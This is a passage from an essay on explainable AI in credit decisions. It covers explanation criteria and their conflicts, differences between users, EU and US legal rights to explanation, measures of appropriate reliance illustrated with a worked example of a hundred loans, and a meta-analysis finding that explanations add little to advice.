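| States limits | No | No | No |

The counterfactual explanation does best. According to *Semantics and explanation* (2020), counterfactual explanations follow the principles that Miller found in everyday explanation, above all the use of a contrast. But this one does well partly because the officer happened to expect approval and one change was enough to reverse the outcome.

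Training might overcome the main weakness of the attributions, since an officer could learn not to read −25 as the gain from a clean record. The paragraph's weakness is harder to fix, because confirming its facts in the file doesn't establish that they led to the refusal.

None of the three comes with a statement of limits. The bank has to add one from what its developers know about the training data and the model's past errors, since one can't derive it from a single output. A better explanation could combine the counterfactual with material from elsewhere:

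> The network recommends refusal instead of approval because of the missed payments in March and April. Without them, the application would have scored 50, the minimum for approval. The low income also lowered the score. The payments are listed on page 3 of the bank statement. The network is unreliable for applicants with seasonal work.

An explanation that is inadequate for one choice may still be useful for another. In Miller's chapter, a personnel department is deciding whether to buy a program that ranks job applications. The staff look at the attributions for a successful male applicant and find that "gymnastics", listed as a hobby, counted against him. They dismiss this as an oddity. Then they see that gymnastics and the presidency of a society for women in technology both counted against a woman whom the program rejected. A counterfactual for her application replaces gymnastics with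 chess and removes the volunteering. The staff learn little about one applicant from a single table of attributions, but comparing applicants shows them enough about the program to decide not to buy it.

### When the criteria conflict

The combined explanation is five sentences long and still leaves out nearly everything the network did. The main conflict is between completeness and simplicity. A complete account is more likely to include whatever turns out to matter, but people can't take in very much. Miller puts the limit of working memory at five to seven variables.

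Miller's survey favours simple explanations. An adult can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops without tracing the full chain of causes back to the Big Bang. The computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez took a similar view of medicine in Communications of the ACM, where she thought it could be enough to clarify a decision for patients with similar conditions, without covering every complexity and exception in the model.

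In the same article, Ben Shneiderman argued that assigning liability requires a detailed audit trail, like the flight recorder data investigators examine after a plane crash. Where Rudin's readable models are feasible, the choice would be unnecessary.

Some of this conflict disappears when we ask who the explanation is for. Van Fraassen calls an answer relatively complete if it implies a full answer when combined with what the question takes for granted. Suppose someone asks whether you wore the black hat or the white hat yesterday, and you reply that you didn't wear the white one. The reply alone doesn't rule out that you wore no hat, but the questioner assumes you wore one of the two, so it tells them which. Similarly, "the missed payments" may be a complete explanation for an officer who knows the pass mark and has read the file, while the applicant would need several more sentences.

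The explanation on the officer's screen should usually be short rather than complete. The officer wants to know why the system recommended one outcome rather than another, and needs the reason for that difference. An investigator looking into a complaint should have the full record. However, the shorter explanation must not leave out a reason that would have changed the officer's decision. If the postcode and the missed payments both contributed to the refusal, an explanation that mentions only the missed payments is true, but it hides the postcode, which the officer would have objected to.

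The designer can't always know which reasons those are. Miller notes that people select causes in a biased way, and according to Communications of the ACM, whoever produces an explanation will be especially tempted to tell a favourable story when legal liability is at stake. Letting the officer ask further questions helps, as in the conversation about the spider. But the officer has to suspect something before asking about it, so a bank should decide in advance which reasons, such as postcode, an explanation must always include if they affected the result.

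Faithfulness and understanding can also conflict, as with pattern 4,117. If the explanation replaces the pattern with the nearest familiar concept, perhaps "irregular spending", and that concept describes it badly, the officer will overrule or follow the system for the wrong reason. It would be better to tell the officer that the network relied on something nobody can yet describe, and let them treat that as a reason for caution. Faithfulness should take priority here because an officer can't allow for a false reason they believe.

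People sometimes have too little time to check a recommendation thoroughly. Miller describes air traffic controllers who must redirect planes within three to five minutes. They can't examine documents as a loan officer can, so they depend more on knowing beforehand when the system is unreliable.

### Users differ

Whether an explanation is understood depends on the person receiving it, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students taking an AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots trying to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots moved identically and differed only in the accompanying text. One gave reasons in English, such as waiting for a gap between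 the boulders, another only announced its moves, and the third displayed a column of unlabelled numbers.

The numbers were the values the program had calculated for each possible move, and it always chose the move with the highest value. They were therefore faithful to how the program chose, but they didn't show why one move was worth more than another. Without labels, hardly anyone could have understood them, though a few students worked out that each number stood for a move. Even so, the students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, while finding the announcements easier to understand. Many believed they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot.

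People without AI training preferred the announcements to the numbers in every respect except intelligence, where they had no clear preference among the three robots. Some of them took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. Both groups trusted the numbers too readily, the students because they thought the numbers reflected a method they could analyse, and the others because the numbers seemed precise and mysterious. Technical training therefore may not stop a bank's staff from trusting an impressive table of attributions too readily.

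Participants ranked the robot that gave reasons in English highest overall. A separate language program wrote those reasons, and it was built to produce what a person might have been thinking while making the same moves. The participants' favourite explanation was therefore designed to be plausible, but wasn't guaranteed to reflect how the robot chose its moves. Ehsan and colleagues asked participants to rank the robots on qualities such as intelligence and friendliness, so the results concern impressions and don't show whether anyone would have made worse decisions. The groups may also have differed in more than their knowledge of AI, though they were similar in age and level of education.

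People also differ in when they want an explanation. *To explain or not?*, Penn State's report on a study published in 2026, describes an experiment with 227 single people on a fictitious dating site. The site told them that it normally found five "top picks" for each user, then showed them two, five or ten. Participants could ask for more information about their results before rating their trust in the system.

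Those who got the expected five trusted the system without needing an explanation. A simple explanation increased trust among those who got ten, while those who got two needed a more detailed one. The researchers had thought people would accept a pleasant surprise at face value, but people were curious about it too. This fits the idea that a why-question contrasts what happened with what the person expected, so when nothing unexpected happens, there is no obvious alternative to contrast it with.

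The study measured trust, and the site's picks were invented, so it can't show who was right to trust them. A loan officer who already thinks that fruit pickers are bad risks won't be surprised when the system recommends refusing one, so the officer won't ask why or find out that the system's scores for seasonal workers are close to guesses. A bank can leave most of an explanation for officers to request, but it should always show the warning about the system's limits.

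## Is an explanation owed to people, and what must it contain by law?

Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have decided that lenders owe people explanations even when their models predict defaults well, although the EU and US rules protect different people and require different things. A bank could accept the six criteria as good practice but still argue that it owes no one an explanation if its network predicts defaults better than its officers do, because customers benefit whether or not anybody can explain the scores. Philosophers disagree about whether that benefit is enough to excuse the bank from explaining them.

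### Is an accurate system enough?

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reviews the case against requiring explanations before arguing for them. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor is justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends. To them, a program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable, however well it did in tests, because experts don't think faces indicate criminality. London observes that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, and that choosing a more explainable but less accurate system can leave diseases undiagnosed. Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups, without explaining any single result.

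Buijsman connects these views with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, on which a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, but a conviction can still be justified if the trial followed rules that usually lead to the right verdict. Likewise, an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused would have no valid complaint if the network was accurate and the bank applied it consistently.

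The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks. Doctors relied on aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, but aspirin works the same way every year. A bank's network can change whenever its developers retrain it, so its past record is less reliable evidence of how it will perform.

Other philosophers think we owe people reasons even if explanations would not improve any decisions. Public schools in Washington, DC, used a model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to dismiss, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in informed self-advocacy. They need to know how the rules work to plan, and what went wrong to get mistakes corrected. An applicant who learns that missed payments led to a rejection can build up a clean record and apply again, or prove that the payments arrived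 on time. Lazar argues instead from democratic legitimacy that those who hold power over others have to account for how they use it, even if they use it well.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a general right to an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to matter much. It is hard to know how rare they are, though, because a bank that gives no explanations cannot count the mistakes that only explanations would expose.

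Buijsman himself argues for explanation on his opponents' terms. An accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because in high-stakes settings a person usually decides what to do with the output. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without advice and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly kept their first answer when the system disagreed. Explanations also help people correct mistakes afterwards. An applicant who sees the bank's data can point out a wrong figure, but has to know the bank's reasoning to object to how it used correct figures.

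The argument shows more clearly that accuracy is insufficient than that explanations are the remedy. In the hotel experiment, letting the system decide alone would have given the best results, and someone who cares only about outcomes could recommend that. Buijsman concedes that attributions and counterfactuals have made little or no difference to people's performance in several experiments. He blames the methods, since participants didn't understand the systems any better either. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to reject it.

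Cordasco and Véliz offer the strongest counterargument in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. An explanation helps people to stand up for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. But in some decisions nobody can list the criteria in advance, because the decision-maker has to discover what matters. For example, an employer choosing a head of research might lose some of the judgement that helps it choose well if it could use only reasons that candidates can verify. Cordasco and Véliz find this conflict in human decisions as well as in AI systems, and conclude that a general requirement to give explanations would make decisions worse.

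Cordasco and Véliz's objection has less force in consumer lending. The bank knows what it wants to predict, and Rudin reported that readable models did as well as opaque ones on FICO's credit data. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that organisations sometimes owe people a full explanation for other reasons, such as fairness or legality.

Buijsman's solution is to let the system approve cases but not reject them. He describes a health insurer whose system pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who examine them without its help. An employee who rejects a claim can then explain why. The bank could similarly let its network approve every application that scores at least 50 and pass the others to an officer who doesn't see the score. The officer's judgement wouldn't be fully independent, because they would know that the network hadn't approved the application and might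 read it more suspiciously. But they could give reasons for a refusal. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that an opaque model can't, because giving one's reasons presupposes recognisable concerns and beliefs. On that view, an attribution describes causes, and users who take it for the system's reasons may rely on it too much.

### What the EU's highest court requires

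The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to explanation. *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) argued that it was, whether or not people called it that. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that it was.

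An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. But the information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, so it couldn't explain the refusal.

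A court in Vienna had to decide what information the agency still owed CK. The court's expert thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency would also have to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

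The CJEU took a different approach, ruling on 27 February 2025 that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The agency also had to explain any difference between its real assessment and the one based on equal weighting.

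The CJEU added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation gives much the same information, so the bank could use the one about the missed payments. But the applicant must also be able to understand which personal data the system used, so the bank couldn't give that counterfactual and omit the postcode.

An explanation under the GDPR therefore has to be both faithful and intelligible. The applicant is less certain to be able to check it, because the ruling doesn't entitle people to everything on the expert's list. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would put trade secrets at risk.

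This procedure works for secrets, but *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* points out that some systems are opaque even to their designers. A bank using such a system may have no explanation to show a judge. Tech Policy Press's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act* concludes that post hoc explanations are too unreliable for contesting decisions, and that the right is feasible only with interpretable models. The CJEU didn't go that far. But if two methods gave the bank conflicting explanations of the same refusal, it would have trouble showing which one described what the network had actually applied.

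The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so whether it applies to a bank with a loan officer depends on what the officer does. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains, the CJEU had already held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The rule would therefore still apply to a bank whose officer nearly always follows the score, but might not if the officer genuinely weighed each application.

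### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person makes the final choice, and its rules address the officer's understanding as well as the applicant's. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The bank should therefore learn that the network's scores are unreliable for seasonal workers.

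Article 14 requires that a system's design enable the people who oversee it to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and overrule it. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 clearly requires a reason for each recommendation, and Article 13 requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A system that gives only a score, with good instructions, might comply even if the officer couldn't tell why this applicant got 20 points.

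Article 86, reprinted in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The bank would have to tell the applicant that a network had scored the application, what part the score played in the officer's decision, and what the main grounds for refusal were.

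Article 86 clearly requires an intelligible explanation, but it is less clear whether the explanation must be faithful to the network. The "main elements" are those of the bank's decision, not the network's calculation. Suppose the network lowered the applicant's score because of the postcode, and the officer then refused the loan because of the missed payments. A letter that described the network's role in general terms and cited the payments might be enough. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants Article 86 to let people challenge AI decisions effectively, and such a letter would hardly help them do that. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, Article 86 gives way where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation, so an applicant whose refusal was in effect decided by the score would probably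 rely on the GDPR.

The right to an explanation was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to *Article 86* at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed obligations for many high-risk systems shortly before that date, including those used in credit assessment. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, so their developers don't yet have to comply with Articles 13 and 14.

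It is unclear whether the delay applies to Article 86. The European Commission proposed postponing the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that basis applicants would have had the right to an explanation since August 2026. But the provision that makes credit scoring high-risk is also in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that until it applies, there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover.

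### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

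The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason just because the applicant may not see its connection with creditworthiness. American law therefore requires faithful reasons, but it requires lenders to do much less than the GDPR does to help applicants understand them. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or provide a counterfactual, so a notice might contain little more than "income" and "missed payments".

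Which reasons count as principal depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant, factor by factor, either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. In the bank's network, applicants who just pass with 50 points have low incomes but no missed payments, so comparing the applicant with them would give only missed payments as a reason. Comparing the applicant with the average applicant would give both missed payments and income. Both lists would be true, but an applicant who received the shorter one wouldn't learn that income had mattered.

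In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that lenders who use post hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on its sample form if it wasn't the real one. It also suggested that "purchasing history" would be too vague if a customer had lost credit because of where they shopped. By this standard, a bank could lawfully make pattern 4,117 a principal reason for refusal only if it could say what the pattern was.

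The two circulars may no longer represent the bureau's position, since it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. However, the circulars only interpret a duty that Congress and Regulation B impose. Without them, lenders would have more room to argue about how thoroughly they must check a post hoc explanation, but they still couldn't refuse someone because of pattern 4,117 and give "low income" as the reason.

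## How can one tell whether an explanation has helped?

A lender can comply with all of these laws without knowing whether its explanations help anyone decide. To find out, it has to choose what to measure, and the same explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Ratings, predictions and accuracy

The easiest method is to ask officers how satisfied they are with the explanations. Their ratings show whether they like the explanations and might read them, but people also gave high marks to the robot that displayed unlabelled numbers. The questions are often poor too. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that many evaluations amounted to asking "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" In others, people chose between an explanation from the new method and an obviously bad one, such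 as one full of grammatical errors.

People can distrust a system and still follow it, so trust ratings are only a rough guide to how they use its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment in which people who said they relied on the system did follow it more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Those who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on the system less. If careful checkers tend to give low ratings, a bank that tries to raise its trust ratings may discourage careful checking.

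Simulatability tests measure whether people can predict the system's recommendations, but not whether they can judge if those recommendations are good. A loan officer might correctly predict that the network will refuse everyone with missed payments and still not know whether those applicants would have repaid.

Decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, is closer to what the bank cares about. The bank can test whether explanations change officers' accuracy by randomly assigning some officers to see them. However, when the network is more accurate than the officers, almost anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, including a false explanation. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers also need to know what each officer would have decided without the network.

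### Decide, see the advice, decide again

In the standard experiment, a participant decides a case alone, sees the system's advice, and then decides again. Only some participants see an explanation with the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took the design from research on how people use advice from other people. In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis found the design in 20 of 22 experiments on appropriate reliance.

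If the officer and the network both favour refusal and the officer sticks to it, nobody can tell whose judgement the officer relied on. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out the cases where the two agree. When one is right and the other wrong, there are four possible outcomes:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right and stays |
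| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right and is misled |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong and is corrected |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong and stays |

They calculate two measures from these outcomes. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of good corrections that the person accepts, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of bad advice that the person resists:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{corrected}}{\text{corrected}+\text{wrong and stays}}\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{\text{right and stays}}{\text{right and stays}+\text{misled}}$$

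Neither RSR nor RAIR is much use alone, since someone who never changes their mind has a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using two AI tools. Both tools gave wrong advice in half of the cases shown, but the researchers had trained one mostly on dengue cases. On average, participants resisted 75% of that tool's bad advice and 58% of the other's, so the badly trained tool looks safer by RSR alone. But they accepted only 12% of its good corrections, compared with 55% of the other tool's.

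### A hundred past loans

Suppose a bank tests its explanations on 100 loans that it granted in the past. For each loan, an officer says whether the borrower repaid, sees the network's answer, and answers again. Before any advice, the results are:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 58 | 12 |
| Officer wrong | 22 | 8 |

Working alone, the officer is right in 70 cases and the network in 80. If the officer never changes an answer the network agrees with, the officer will always get 58 cases right and 8 wrong, so the result depends on the 34 cases where they disagree.

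Without explanations, the officer accepts 11 of the 22 good corrections and rejects 9 of the 12 bad ones, for 58 + 11 + 9 = 78 right answers. After the bank adds persuasive explanations, the officer accepts 18 good corrections but rejects only 3 bad ones, for 58 + 18 + 3 = 79 right answers.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 78 | 79 |
| Good corrections accepted (RAIR) | 50% | 82% |
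| Bad advice resisted (RSR) | 75% | 25% |
| Disagreements in which the officer follows the network | 14 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

With explanations, the officer gained seven good corrections but lost six answers that had been right, so a bank that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped slightly. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people accept good advice by the rate at which they accept bad advice. That ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1, so the officer with explanations hardly distinguishes good advice from bad.

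Another useful comparison is with someone who follows the network in as many disagreements as the officer, chosen at random. Following it in 14 would give about 74 right answers on average, so without explanations the officer's judgement added about four. Following it in 27 would give about 78, so with explanations the officer's judgement added only one. The explanations raised accuracy by making the officer defer more often to a network that was usually right.

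Researchers speak of synergy when a person and a system together do better than the better of the two alone. If $A$ is accuracy,

$$\text{synergy}=A_{\text{together}}-\max(A_{\text{person}},A_{\text{system}})$$

The officer and the network together score lower than the network alone, by 2 points without explanations and 1 point with them. Both scores are far below the 92 that the officer could have reached by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the network's. But a study that compared the pair only with the officer working alone would report a gain of nine points.

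The same answers can also give very different rates of overreliance, depending on the definition. Under an older definition, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of the 22 experiments, a person overrelies whenever their final answer matches wrong advice. The network was wrong 20 times, and the officer's final answer agreed with it in 11 of those cases without explanations and 17 with them, or 55% and 85%. These figures include eight cases where the officer had already made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues exclude those eight cases and count only those where wrong advice changed a right answer, which gives 25% and 75%. They consider the distinction ethically important because causing a mistake is different from failing to prevent one.

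It isn't clear whether the officer with explanations follows the network too much or too little. The officer gave 79 right answers and would have given 80 by following the network every time, which suggests too little reliance. But 9 of the officer's 13 avoidable mistakes came from accepting bad advice, a sign of too much reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out this contradiction in published research and resolve it by separating how often people follow a system from how well they choose when to follow it.

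In the example, a perfect judge would follow the network in 22 of the 34 disagreements and score 92. The officer followed it 14 times without explanations and 27 times with them. Following it in 14 well-chosen cases would have scored 84, so the officer without explanations lost 8 points by following it too rarely and another 6 by choosing badly. Following it in 27 well-chosen cases would have scored 87, so the officer with explanations lost only 5 points by following it too often, but another 8 by choosing badly. To improve on this, the bank needs to help the officer recognise bad advice.

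Real experiments have found milder versions of this pattern. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people rejected bad advice less often when they saw explanations with examples than when they saw no explanations, though they accepted more good corrections than people who saw feature attributions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no evidence that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

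### When even an ideal participant would fail

An officer can reach 92 only if something in the files shows whether the network or the officer is right. If the network's mistakes followed no recognisable pattern and the officer's own judgement gave no clue either, the officer would do best to follow the network every time and score 80. It would be unfair to blame the officer for missing the other 12.

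Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make a more general objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers shouldn't conclude that people decided badly without first asking whether an ideal participant, who takes in everything on the screen and reasons perfectly, could have worked out the best decision. The best decision is the one most likely to pay off given the available information, even if it turns out badly. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast hasn't made a mistake if it stays dry.

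One of their examples is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants know that a system predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how common delays are. They lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. Suppose the system is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, its warnings are right 80% of the time, and an ideal participant follows them. If only one flight in ten is delayed, then out of 100 flights the system correctly warns about 8 and wrongly warns about 18, so an ideal participant ignores the warnings. The system is 80% accurate in both cases, so participants can't tell which one they are in. Researchers who count every accepted wrong prediction as overreliance are therefore partly measuring how well participants guessed the frequency of delays.

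Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 published experiments on AI-assisted decisions to check whether participants had enough information to find the best decision. This test applied to 39 of the experiments, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave every group enough information, and another 3 did so for some groups. In 4 cases the publication was too vague to tell. The experiments date from 2018 to 2021, so practice may have improved since.

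The other experiments are still useful despite these numbers. If researchers assign participants at random and those with explanations get more answers right, the explanations improved their accuracy. The objection is to the further claim that participants were biased or should have done better. For the bank, the fall in resistance from 75% to 25% would still be a real effect, but the bank couldn't call the officer's decisions poor without knowing how good a decision the files allowed.

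Hullman and colleagues' recommendations amount to these requirements for a sound experiment:

- Participants know what they can choose, what might happen, and how the researchers will score each result.
- They learn how common each outcome is, or see its probability in each case. Any accuracy figure for the system must fit the cases they will actually see.
- The researchers pay participants by the same rule they use to judge them. Only 7 of the 39 experiments did this, and 14 paid a flat fee.
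- The researchers compare the results with the best score an ideal participant could achieve, not with 100%.
- They simulate that participant beforehand, to check that the advice is worth using at all.

One objection is that real loan officers rarely know such probabilities but do know things about borrowers that the researchers don't. Hullman and colleagues suggest including that knowledge by treating the participant's first answer as information, so that the task is to choose between that answer and the system's. This suits the two-step experiment well, but the experiment is artificial in another way, because it makes people think before they see the advice. An officer who sees the network's recommendation as soon as the file opens may never form an independent view.

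Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same approach to explanations. They estimate the best results anyone could achieve with an explanation, how much better those are than what people already achieve without it, and how much the explanation actually changes people's results. If an explanation could add little to what officers already know, the bank needs a different one. If it could add a lot but officers' results barely change, the bank should look at how it presents the explanation or trains its staff.

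### How often researchers test explanations on people

Guo, Wu and colleagues note that an explanation calculated from the file and the recommendation would not help an ideal decision-maker who already had both. Such an explanation can help only by making the information easier for real people to use, so finding out whether it does requires testing it on them.

Suh and her colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory looked for such tests in 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "user interview" or "human evaluation" and read the 253 papers they found. Of these, 128 included tests of their explanations on people, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. The 128 papers make up 0.7% of the total. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the team had expected 30% or 40%.

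The true share is probably higher than 0.7%. The search missed any paper that tested explanations on people but didn't use one of the chosen terms in its title or abstract, and the total may include papers that had no explanation method to test. Moshkovitz and colleagues put the share of studies with users at 11%, and an earlier review cited by Suh and colleagues found such studies in about a fifth of 300 papers. Even by the highest of these figures, most explanation methods haven't been tested on people. Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts.

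The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were much larger, with about 309 participants on average, and they measured behaviour instead of relying on opinions. But 20 of the 22 used laypeople, mostly recruited online, and in seven the researchers simulated the AI system. In about half of the 22, the researchers acknowledged that the tasks didn't match the participants' expertise or that the participants had little at stake. A bank should therefore be cautious about applying the results to experienced loan officers.

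Most of these experiments also had people choose between fixed answers, one of which was right. A language model might instead recommend a smaller loan on stricter terms and give three reasons, only two of which are sound. The officer could accept part of the recommendation and change the rest, but RAIR and RSR do not cover such a decision. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for this kind of advice.

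## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Whether explanations improve decisions depends on what one compares them with. In the example of the hundred past loans, the officer's 79 right answers with explained advice can look excellent, slightly better or slightly worse:

| Comparison | What it measures | Difference in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | What the advice and the explanations achieve together | +9 (79 against 70) |
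| Explained advice against unexplained advice | What the explanations add | +1 (79 against 78) |
| Officer with explained advice against the network alone | Whether the officer improves on the network | −1 (79 against 80) |

If a bank only compares officers who get both the system's advice and its explanations with officers who get neither, it will attribute to the explanations a gain that comes almost entirely from the advice.

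Experiments use different tasks and scoring systems, so researchers convert the results to a common scale before combining them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The scale in the studies below is Hedges' *g*:

$$g=J\cdot\frac{M_1-M_2}{s}$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average scores of the two groups, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. $J$ is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a one-point difference between the groups gives a *g* of about 0.1. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

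### An experiment with evenly matched people and systems

Researchers used to justify explainable AI by citing experiments in which people performed better when a system explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that these gains had appeared only where the system alone outperformed both the people and the best team of person and system. People in those experiments may have improved merely by deferring to the system more often, like the officer in the loan example.

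They therefore tested systems that were about as accurate as the participants. Haag describes the three tasks as judging the sentiment of beer reviews, judging the sentiment of book reviews, and answering law school questions. Some participants saw the system's answer with a confidence rating. Others also saw explanations, such as highlighted words that had counted towards the answer.

People and systems together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't increase this gain. They made participants more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

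If a person and a system are equally accurate, the number of cases where only the system is right equals the number where only the person is right. So someone who follows the system more often, without getting better at choosing when to follow it, will lose about as many right answers as they gain.

### What explanations add to advice

In 2026, Haag combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, participants made decisions that were right or wrong, and different groups received different kinds of support.

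Explained advice was clearly better than no advice, with a *g* of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76) among about 4,589 participants. It was only slightly better than unexplained advice, with a *g* of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) among 7,706 participants. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.09 means about one more right answer in a hundred.

Further experiments have made this estimate more precise but have hardly changed its size. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), covered 14 papers and also reported an effect of 0.09, but with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18, so the data were still compatible with no effect.

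Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which depends, for example, on whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random, removed participants afterwards, or reported their results selectively. The benefit of adding explanations rose with this risk:

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations to advice (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
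| High | 0.28 |

Only four of the 33 experiments had a high risk, so the last figure is rough. But without those four, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and its interval again included zero (−0.01 to 0.15). In the comparison with no advice, by contrast, the low-risk experiments found larger gains than the high-risk ones. It is therefore fairly certain that advice helps people, but much less certain that explaining it adds anything on average.

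Haag found that the type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, with widely overlapping intervals. In the 2024 version, counterfactuals scored 0.17 and feature attributions 0.06. The order reversed when Haag added more experiments, so a bank shouldn't use these averages to choose between the two. The averages also don't show whether explanations that meet the six criteria would help more, because few experiments check whether an explanation answers the participant's question or bears on a choice they can make.

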